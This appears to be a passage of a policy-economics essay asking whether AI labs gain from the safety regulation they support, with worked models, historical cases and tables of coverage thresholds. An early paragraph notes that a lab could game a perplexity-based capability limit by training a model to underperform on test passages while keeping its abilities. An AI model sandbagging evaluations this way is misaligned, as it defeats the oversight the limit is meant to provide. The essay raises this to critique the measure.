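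Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab that wanted to pass one would first have to show that it had adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

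A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each word or part of a word). If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N)

If the model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, as if it had been choosing at random among four words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity that no lab's model could go below without approval.

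The limit would leave labs free to race until they reached it. After that, the first lab to prove its safeguards adequate would be the first to go on, so competition would reward safety work. The limit would also shrink leads, because the others could catch up while the leader prepared its case. But if the labs themselves decide whether their safeguards are adequate, each has a reason to accept weak evidence. The proposal would have to apply as soon as a lab trains a model, because if it applied only at release, labs could pass the limit internally.

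Perplexity is a convenient measure because it is a single number, takes little compute to calculate, and tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models on more text. But Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans did. Labs would therefore have to choose a level beyond human performance, and nobody knows what level is safe.

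Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

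That last objection describes an offset. A lab that had reached the perplexity limit could use its spare computing power for reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Something similar has already happened to limits based on training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning for each answer. A small version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

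A lab could game the limit even more simply by training a model to predict the test passages slightly worse while leaving its other abilities intact. Keeping the passages secret would make this harder, as would adding limits on a model's ability to program, do scientific research and work unsupervised. But the labs would have to agree on the tests, and each would prefer tests on which its own models looked weak.

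## When does an incumbent gain from regulation that burdens its rivals?

Some companies have asked governments for rules that cost them money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a firm can profit from such a rule. When the rule raises its competitors' costs, they produce less, and the firm can charge more or sell more. The firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost per unit sold.

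A firm can profit from raising its rivals' costs even if they stay in business. Unlike the older tactic of selling at a loss until a rival gives up, this doesn't require the firm to lose money first or to have more cash than its rivals. Salop and Scheffman point out that a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to make, and the price is P = 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. If their costs per unit are c₁ and c₂, firm 1 earns (1 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁)q₁, and its best output is (1 − q₂ − c₁)/2. Firm 2 reasons the same way. Solving the two equations together gives firm 1 an output of (1 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3 and a profit of

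(1 − 2c₁ + c₂)²/9

Firm 1's cost counts twice in this formula and its rival's cost counts once, so firm 1 gains from a rule that raises its rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own. In the table, both firms start with a unit cost of 0.2. Customers' gain is the value they get from the product beyond what they pay.

| Rule | Price | Total output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Customers' gain |
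|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.142 |
| Adds 0.05 to both firms' unit costs | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Adds 0.02 to firm 1's and 0.10 to firm 2's | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.082 | 0.043 | 0.122 |

The lopsided rule raises the price by 0.04, which is twice firm 1's extra cost. The equal rule raises the price by only 0.033 while adding 0.05 to each firm's costs, so both lose.

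Salop and Scheffman's own model has one dominant firm and many small rivals that take the price as given. Let σ be the dominant firm's market share, ε the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and η the percentage by which the small rivals expand when it does. A small increase in regulation pays for the dominant firm if

rise in its average cost < (rise in rivals' marginal cost)/(1 + ε/((1 − σ)η))

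where marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. With a market share of 60 percent and η = 2, the dominant firm gains if its own cost rises by less than 62 percent of its rivals' increase when ε is 0.5, but by less than 29 percent when ε is 2. The strategy therefore works best for products that people keep buying when they become dearer, such as cigarettes.

Such a rule is harder to pass. In the two-firm example, firm 1 gains 0.011 from the lopsided rule and firm 2 loses 0.028, so firm 2 should be willing to spend more on lobbying. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) considers a government that sides with whichever group stands to gain or lose more. That government adopts a rule only if the rule raises the industry's total profit, so it would reject this one. A firm therefore has a better chance of winning a rule that raises its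 rivals' costs when those rivals have little profit to lose.

### Costs that are the same for everyone

Potential entrants have less to lose than established firms because they have not yet built anything. Keeping them out also protects the incumbent's price as effectively as restraining an existing competitor, so Salop and colleagues call them a "better buy".

Fixed compliance costs are a simple way to keep entrants out. A company may have to pay for audits, reports and lawyers whatever its size. If these cost $5 million a year, they take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in annual sales, but 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion. Hviid and Olczak write in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output.

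A fixed cost works differently because it doesn't change the cost of making another unit. Firms that stay in the market produce the same amount at the same price and earn less. An incumbent benefits only if the fixed cost keeps a rival from entering the market or drives one out.

Suppose firm 2 has not yet entered and must spend 0.06 to set up. It expects to earn 0.071, so without a rule it enters and clears 0.011. A rule that costs each firm a fixed 0.02 makes entry unprofitable. Firm 1 then has the market to itself and earns 0.14 after paying its own compliance costs, about twice what it would have earned with a competitor. The price is 0.60 instead of 0.467, and customers' gain drops from 0.142 to 0.080. (Society as a whole loses much less, about 0.004, because nobody spends the 0.06 on a second set-up.)

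If firm 2 had already paid to set up, it would stay, because its payoff of 0.071 would still cover the 0.02 cost of the rule. Firm 1 would then lose 0.02 without gaining anything. So an incumbent may want the rule before a competitor sets up and oppose it afterward.

A strict quality standard can even drive out a firm that already exceeds it. In Lutz (2005), *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation*, a domestic firm sells the cheaper product and a foreign rival the better one, although the domestic firm could develop quality at two thirds of the rival's cost. The government sets a standard below the rival's quality but too high for the domestic firm to profit from selling the lower-quality product. The domestic firm switches to selling the higher-quality product, and the foreign firm can't then earn a profit at any quality the law allows. The domestic firm's profit rises about 23-fold,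 while the share of customers who buy anything falls from 80 to 50 percent. If the foreign firm were the more efficient one, the same standard would drive out the domestic firm, so a company that lobbies for a strict standard risks being driven out itself if it misjudges who can meet the standard most cheaply.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Few companies would succeed by asking a legislature to hurt their competitors. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how they get help. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations as a government economist, and was surprised that people in the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules, and that some even feared he would get rid of the rules.

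Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could help pay for the politicians' campaigns. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argues that lasting social regulation needs both kinds of supporter.

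The two groups want different details in a law. A bootlegger would oppose a law against drinking on Sundays, since it would reduce his sales too. Yandle therefore looks for clues in how a law works, such as stricter limits for new plants than for existing ones, or a requirement to use a particular technology when a limit on pollution would do.

His favourite example has both features. From 1977, US law required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups mostly welcomed this. So did the eastern coal industry, whose coal was high in sulphur, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

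The gain is easier to see with the logging restrictions that protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser limited logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, while the government closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser's profit for one quarter rose by 81 percent. The company employed biologists to look for owls on land it didn't own.

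Susan Dudley, another economist who worked in government, finds in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that the pattern is universal, although the moral arguments that succeed vary by administration. That universality is also a weakness, because almost every rule benefits some company and anyone who looks for a bootlegger will usually find one. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* also objects that Yandle's original article leaves out voters, who may want a law regardless of what either group thinks.

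Salop and colleagues offer a partial test of whether a company supported a rule in order to raise its rivals' costs. The test rules out that motive if the rule could not plausibly have raised the market price by more than it raised the company's own average cost. If the rule could have done so, the motive is still unproven, because a company may stand to gain from a rule and support it for some other reason. The cases below therefore need separate evidence of what companies wanted from a rule and how it affected them.

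### Steam mills and water mills

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, phased in a nine-hour daily limit for those under 13, and provided for four inspectors to enforce the rules. Marvel's *Factory Regulation* (1977) argues that leading manufacturers wanted the act because it would restrict output and raise textile prices. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (Jane Takes on History, 2020) explains that the big mills mostly ran on steam, while smaller mills on rivers relied more on children and worked them for long hours to make up for time lost to droughts and floods.

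An invented example shows how steam mills could have gained from the act. Suppose steam mills spin a pound of yarn for 8 pence and water mills for 10. Customers need yarn from both, so the price is 10 pence. The act adds half a penny to the steam mills' cost and 2 pence to the water mills'. If customers still need some yarn from water mills, the price rises to 12 pence, and the steam mills' profit rises from 2 pence a pound to 3.5. The water mills break even both before and after the act, so they have little reason to fight it.

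The cost difference was probably real. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli 1980) cites data from individual districts and factories implying that children's share of the workforce in 1835 was 50 to 200 percent higher in water mills than in steam mills.

There is some evidence that manufacturers shaped the law. A reform of Parliament in 1832 had given them more political power. Harbor's *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850* adds that they were well represented on the commission whose report led to the act, and that the idea of inspectors came from manufacturers who gave evidence to it. But this evidence concerns manufacturers in general, not owners of steam mills. The *Factories Act 1833* also contains a concession that fits Marvel's theory badly. It let owners of mills on streams make up time lost to too little or too much water, at three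 hours a week. A steam-mill owner who wanted to hold back the water mills would hardly have asked for that, though he might have accepted it to reduce opposition.

Other groups also had motives for supporting the Act. Özgür (2012), in *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act*, describes two of the rival explanations. The economist Nassau Senior wrote in 1837 that adult spinners had campaigned about children to shorten their own hours and raise their pay. Karl Polanyi, writing in the twentieth century, thought landlords were resisting the mill owners, who wanted cheap food. Harbor supports Senior's account with a resolution from a public meeting in Leeds in 1831, which predicted that a restriction would bring many adult men into work. Some support was probably sincere, and UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* lists textile manufacturers among the champions of a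 humanitarian campaign.

Marvel's argument about the act's effect relies on how inspectors enforced it. They penalised small mills disproportionately, but according to Jane Takes on History, he isn't certain whether the big mills had influenced the inspectors or the small mills had broken the law more often. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, supports the second explanation. It describes the small mills and water mills as the worst in every respect, so impartial inspectors would have fined them more. It also says these mills were already losing to steam, which makes it hard to blame their decline on the act.

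It is also uncertain how much the act reduced child labour. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle cites figures showing that the share of textile workers under 13 fell from 13.4 percent in 1835 to 4.7 percent in 1838, then later rose to 10.4 percent in 1869. She finds it fairly convincing that the laws did little to deter employers, because fines were small and enforcement was lax. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, finds that children's share of the workforce in cotton mills had fallen significantly before any effective law existed, as experienced adult workers became available. If the act barely constrained employers, it can't have raised their costs by much, whatever its supporters intended.

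### Cotton dust

Share prices offer a more direct way to measure who gains. If investors expect a rule to raise a company's profits, its shares should rise on news that makes the rule more likely to take effect. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, applied this method to an American limit on cotton dust in textile mills. The dust causes brown lung disease. They concluded that the limit had favoured larger cotton firms.

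Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, then looked at the main events in the standard's history and could not confirm this. No single event moved textile shares significantly. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the industry to lose or be unaffected, and larger cotton firms had no advantage.

Results of this kind depend heavily on which days researchers examine. Investors often anticipate a decision, so the share price may already reflect it when the government announces it. The study that covers more of the standard's history is therefore somewhat more convincing.

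The companies' actions are also evidence against a hidden plan to raise rivals' costs. Their trade association fought the standard all the way to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1981. Individual members may have privately hoped to lose, but the public record is one of opposition. Under the standard, brown lung, which had affected tens of thousands of American textile workers in the 1970s, became rare as mills installed cleaner and more productive machines.

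### Philip Morris and the Tobacco Control Act

Philip Morris, which sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, openly supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco. Its main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, and critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. The law limits advertising, which a challenger needs more than a famous brand does. It also requires the FDA to review products introduced after February 2007, while letting older ones stay on sale. Yandle regards this kind of favour to existing products as a clue.

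Jane Takes on History follows Yandle in interpreting Philip Morris's campaign as a way to raise smaller competitors' costs. Internal documents suggest a wider set of reasons. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, who studied the documents in 2005, found that the company wanted regulation mainly to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. It also hoped that regulation would improve its position in lawsuits. None of these benefits requires rivals' costs to rise, although the company could have wanted that as well.

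Philip Morris's market share stayed at about half for years afterwards, though the law may have kept it from falling. The FDA did not clear any new cigarettes under the law until 2013, when it cleared two from Lorillard, a rival.

The serious threat came from electronic cigarettes, which the FDA did not bring under these rules until 2016. They spread quickly, and in 2018 Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, paid $12.8 billion for a minority stake in the market leader, Juul. Altria later wrote off nearly all of the investment. A rule that burdens known competitors may do little for an incumbent if customers can switch to a product the rule does not cover.

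### Mattel and the toy safety law

In 2007 the toy company Mattel recalled millions of toys, some because their paint contained lead. That September, The New York Times reported that the largest American toy makers were asking the federal government to require safety testing, because the recalls had damaged public confidence. In 2008 Congress passed a law that limited lead in children's products and required independent laboratories to test them.

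The law allowed a company to test its toys in its own laboratory if the regulator was satisfied that managers could not influence the results. In 2009 the regulator approved several of Mattel's laboratories. A large company could spread the cost of a laboratory over millions of toys, whereas a small workshop had to pay an outsider to test each design, even if it sold only a few dozen copies.

Makers of handmade toys said the tests would ruin them, and at least one German manufacturer of wooden toys stopped selling in the United States. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and it does not show that Mattel gained sales. The regulator postponed many of the testing requirements, and in 2011 Congress relaxed them for businesses with revenue of no more than $1 million that made no more than 7,500 units of a product.

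Mattel had reason to want regulation even if it had no plan to hurt small competitors. Parents who stop trusting toys in general buy fewer of Mattel's, and because the company had just recalled millions of toys, its own promises would not have reassured many people. Permission to use its own laboratories looks more like an advantage over rivals, but it was also practical because Mattel already had the equipment and staff.

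### Concentration after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides better evidence that regulation can help incumbents than the older cases do. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small ones, so a standard measure of concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained market share.

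Most of the overall change had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention. Some websites may also have dropped small suppliers for handling personal data badly, which was the kind of change the law was meant to produce.

The law seems to have discouraged new products too. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that about a third left after the law took effect, while the number of new apps fell by half. The theory of fixed compliance costs predicts this, because a developer has to pay those costs before knowing whether anyone will want the app.

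But the biggest beneficiaries, Google and Facebook, had not asked for the law, and they lobbied to weaken it while the EU was drafting it. In March 2019, after the law had been in force for ten months, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called on other countries to adopt similar rules. By then his company had already paid for much of the compliance work that a new competitor would still have to pay for. A company's support for a rule may therefore be better evidence that the company has already paid to comply than evidence of why the rule exists.

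### Why a selfish motive does not make a rule bad

Salop and colleagues note that a single regulation can raise both producers' profits and consumers' welfare. People outside the market can gain as well. In the two-firm example, the rule that adds 0.02 to firm 1's unit cost and 0.10 to firm 2's reduces the combined gains of firms and customers by 0.038. Suppose each unit sold does 0.2 of harm to outsiders and the rule halves this. Total harm then falls by 0.057, which is more than the 0.038 loss, so the rule is worth having. If each unit did only 0.1 of harm, the rule would prevent 0.029 of harm, which is less than the loss, and it would be a mistake. Firm 1's profit rises by 0.011 in both cases, so its support for the rule is not evidence that the rule is worth having.

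Motive matters more when choosing between versions of a rule. Suppose a different design would prevent just as much harm per unit but add only 0.02 to each firm's costs.

| Rule, if each unit does 0.2 of harm | Harm prevented | Cost to firms and customers | Net benefit to society | Change in firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.02 to firm 1's unit cost and 0.10 to firm 2's | 0.057 | 0.038 | 0.019 | +0.011 |
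| Adds 0.02 to both | 0.055 | 0.014 | 0.041 | −0.004 |

The cheaper design is about twice as good for society, but firm 1 would lobby for the more expensive one. So when a large company asks for regulation, a legislator has good reason to check whether smaller firms could achieve the same safety at a lower cost. The scrubber law was more expensive than it needed to be, because a limit on sulphur would have let power plants choose cleaner coal instead. The 2011 change to the toy law was meant to let smaller firms achieve the same safety at a lower cost.

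### Fewer competitors in a race

Pushing out a competitor may have a benefit in a race that it wouldn't have in an ordinary market, because fewer firms may race more slowly, as in Gan's model of racing labs. But it also gives the remaining firms more market power. If a lab's exit cost customers $20 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the exit would have to reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points to be worth it.

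Market power can also undo the benefit by making victory more valuable. In the earlier example of N firms that race for a prize, each unit of speed added h to the probability of disaster and cost c in chips and staff. If the prize is worth v, total speed X satisfies

(h + c/v)X = (N − 1)/N

When h and c are both 0.5 and the prize is 1, the risk of disaster is 33 percent with three firms and 25 percent with two. But if the third firm's exit lets the winner raise prices enough to double the prize, the remaining two firms speed up until the risk is back at 33 percent.

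Fixed compliance costs are also likely to push out the wrong firms, because small companies are usually too far behind for their exit to slow the leaders.

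## Do AI firms that support regulation stand to gain from it?

Frontier AI companies have backed some safety laws and fought others, and several have changed their positions. Critics accuse companies that ask for regulation of trying to burden their competitors. They accuse Anthropic most often because it has asked for the most regulation.

### Who backed what

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Altman and two colleagues wrote the same month that weaker models, including open-source ones, should need no licences or audits. But in June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before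 release would be "disastrous".

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead. Meta said the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, supported the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls "mixed feelings", because a law written so early could have created pointless requirements and missed the main dangers.

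SB 53 required much less, and Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, though both spoke well of it after the governor signed it. Google took no prominent position, but Chamber of Progress, a trade group it helps fund, opposed the bill.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after the governor negotiated a weaker version. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had criticised the stricter text that June as too broad and a risk to smaller companies. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state assembly. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

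Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for federal law in June 2026. Anthropic's (2026) framework would let a government agency stop the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's plan would make developers submit models to a federal testing centre before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The most detailed part of OpenAI's plan is the one that would override state laws.

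VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for a law, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on capability, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". These positions differ more than they seem to. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Reset to Zero* that Amodei wants an agency able to stop a training run, while OpenAI's essay names no role for government and no means of enforcement.

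### The charge and the replies

Regulatory capture means that regulation ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Clark called the attack perplexing. Amodei replied mainly that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

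Sacks has since made the argument more precisely, writing of Amodei's November plan, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and saying that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In response to the September essay, he said instead that the leading labs can slow down without anyone's permission if they want to (Saunders 2026, in *AIPolitics 29*).

Other critics start from Anthropic's position in the market. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Fudan University's AI governance centre reads Amodei's policy essay partly as a message to investors that Anthropic has a head start in complying with regulation.

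In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is sometimes true.

Nobody outside an AI firm can observe its motives for supporting a law, but the law's text shows who has to comply, and that narrows down which competitors it could hurt.

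### Where the thresholds lie

Nearly every law and proposal sets a coverage threshold in computing power, meaning the total number of calculations used to train a model. Most also add a financial test.

| Law or proposal | Training calculations | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 | None |
| SB 53, main duties | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million |
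| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Over 10^26 | Over $100 million spent on training such models |
| RAISE Act, final version | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | Over 10^26 | None |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research spending over $1 billion a year |

SB 53 also puts a few lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, on developers that pass the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the FRONTIER Act's definition. That bill's heavier duties depend on a developer's size, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts about five companies in the top tier.

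At rough 2025 prices, an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. Training a model with 10^25 calculations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million. The cost rises to $140 million at 10^26 and $1.4 billion at 10^27, the approximate level of today's leading models according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). So a threshold of 10^26 exempts almost every start-up, while many could afford to train a model that reaches 10^25.

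The money tests matter more than this suggests. The table below applies four of the rules to invented companies.

| Company | SB 53 | EU AI Act, if it sells in Europe | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab: revenue $50 billion, model of 10^27 | Main duties | Yes | Heavier duties | Yes |
| New lab: no revenue, spends $2 billion a year, model of 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Yes | Heavier duties | Yes |
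| Software company: AI revenue $1 billion, model of 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up: revenue $50 million, model of 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Start-up: revenue $50 million, model of 3 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI belong in the top row. The new lab resembles Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had raised about $3 billion by mid-2025 without selling a product. An earlier federal draft used revenue alone and would have missed such a company. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this gap the "Ilya loophole".

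Sacks attacked the 10^25 figure in October, when a bill Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress, warning that the figure would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). It would not do so under the June framework, because a company must also meet one of the financial tests. His objection would be much stronger against a law that used 10^25 alone, as the EU does.

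Sacks has a stronger case on custom models. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the original training run together with any later substantial modification. Read literally, it might cover a company that downloads a very large open-weight model and substantially modifies it, even if the company's own share of the computing was small. A clear rule on who counts as the developer of a modified model would solve this.

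### Who could lose

Since small entrants are mostly exempt, the likely losers are larger companies, including those about to cross a threshold. Anthropic lobbyist Cesar Fernandez told WIRED that "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in revenue. WIRED's reporter disagreed, arguing that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars and that a handful of start-ups could soon qualify. Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor competes with Anthropic's own, had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue by November 2025. It also trains models, so under a rule like Anthropic's, only the computing threshold could keep such a company exempt.

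Suppose that complying costs $25 million a year, and that a company makes 25 cents of profit on every extra dollar of revenue. A company that crosses the $500 million line then makes less profit than it would just below it, until its revenue reaches $600 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year would get there in about three months and would hardly notice the loss, but one that grows by 5 percent a year would need almost four years and might prefer to stay below the line.

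Fixed costs also take a larger share of revenue at lagging frontier firms than at the leaders, so Sacks is right about how the burden is distributed. If compliance cost, hypothetically, $50 million a year, it would take a tenth of the revenue of a company at the threshold. The extra cost to the largest labs may be lower, because much of the work is already routine there.

Anthropic's framework could disadvantage developers of open-weight models in ways that go beyond money, because it would require models to be assessed as deployed, taking active safeguards into account. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block it, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The same model would therefore look more dangerous if its developer released it openly. The framework's remedies also include restricting access to a model already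 in use, which is impossible once people have copies.

Anthropic sells access to its models, so it would gain if strict rules kept strong open-weight competitors off the market. There is also a safety case for treating open-weight models differently, since a developer can't repair or withdraw a dangerous model that people have downloaded. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about open-weight models.

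The computing threshold would miss some of them anyway. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 calculations, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token of training text. That is less than a third of the lowest threshold in the table. If a follower this efficient gets close to the leaders, exempting it could undermine the mandated minimum for everyone else.

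Beyond the safety rules it proposes, Anthropic supports measures that would hurt foreign developers most. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The framework also calls for sharing reports of distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. There are security arguments for both measures, but they also slow competitors directly, while mandatory testing does so only as a side effect.

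### How an exemption helps entrants

*Safety vs. Performance* (2024), by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues, models how much an entrant gains when it faces looser safety demands than an established company. In the paper, the demands differ because of reputation, as the public punishes a well-known company for an unsafe model and pays less attention to a new one. A legal threshold would create a similar difference in safety demands.

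Each company trains a model on data that teaches two partly conflicting goals, performance and safety. Let L be the error on one goal of a model that serves only the other. With unlimited data, a company that gives performance a weight of α has

performance error = (1 − α)²L

safety error = α²L

If the incumbent must keep its safety error at or below a limit τ, the largest weight it can give performance is α = √(τ/L). Its performance error is then (√L − √τ)², and more data will not reduce it. The entrant has no safety limit, so it can put all its weight on performance, and its only disadvantage is having less data.

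Suppose L is 1 and an entrant with n thousand training examples has a performance error of 1/√n. These numbers are made up, but the pattern follows from the equations.

| Limit on the incumbent's safety error | Incumbent's performance error | Examples the entrant needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (strict) | 0.25 | 16,000 |
| 0.64 | 0.04 | 625,000 |
| 0.81 (loose) | 0.01 | 10 million |
| None | 0 | No amount is enough |

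The stricter the limit on the incumbent, the less data the entrant needs to catch up, even though the incumbent has unlimited data. If both companies faced the same limit, the entrant could never catch up with an incumbent that has unlimited data.

An incumbent that wanted to keep entrants out should therefore oppose exempting them. All the American laws and proposals above, including those Anthropic supports and the licensing scheme OpenAI suggested in 2023, exempt small companies. This counts against the simplest version of the charge of regulatory capture, in which large labs want rules that hold back start-ups.

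A company that supports regulation may still gain from it when new entrants are exempt. The model is a simple statistical one, and real customers pay for some kinds of safety, which makes an exempt entrant's product less attractive to them. The exemption also ends when the entrant grows. Legislators might never have passed these laws without the exemption, so a company could accept it to get a rule that binds its larger rivals, much as steam-mill owners may have accepted a concession to water mills in 1833.

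### A motive that does not need a victim

The main rival explanation, from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, is that even a selfish firm may want common constraints because they relieve the pressure to cut safety. In the earlier example based on their paper, a floor left both firms better off.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that executives who warn about AI while spending billions to build it may prefer a slower race but be unwilling to slow down alone. Anthropic gave this reason when it endorsed SB 53, saying that without the law, labs with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

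Sacks suggests that the labs simply go ahead and slow down, but they may need the government's help to do so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms may either race or hold back at intermediate levels of danger. A law could lead them to hold back. The labs may also need legal permission to agree on a slower pace, since competitors who jointly restrict what they develop risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

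Wanting a safer race and wanting market power can lead a firm to support the same regulation. Dziuda told UChicago News that the best policy may combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. In that model, fewer firms make the race safer, so a company that wanted only a safer race might still favour rules that keep others out. A better test of its motives might be whether it supports a publicly funded AI project that puts safety first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project could make private firms more cautious, but it would also be a new competitor, which a firm seeking market power would not want.

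### Evidence that would tell the motives apart

The two explanations do make different predictions about some rules.

| Evidence | If the aim is to raise rivals' costs | If the aim is relief from the race |
|---|---|---|
| Small, distant entrants are exempt | The firm objects | The firm does not mind |
| The rule costs the supporter more than its rivals | The firm objects | The firm may accept it |
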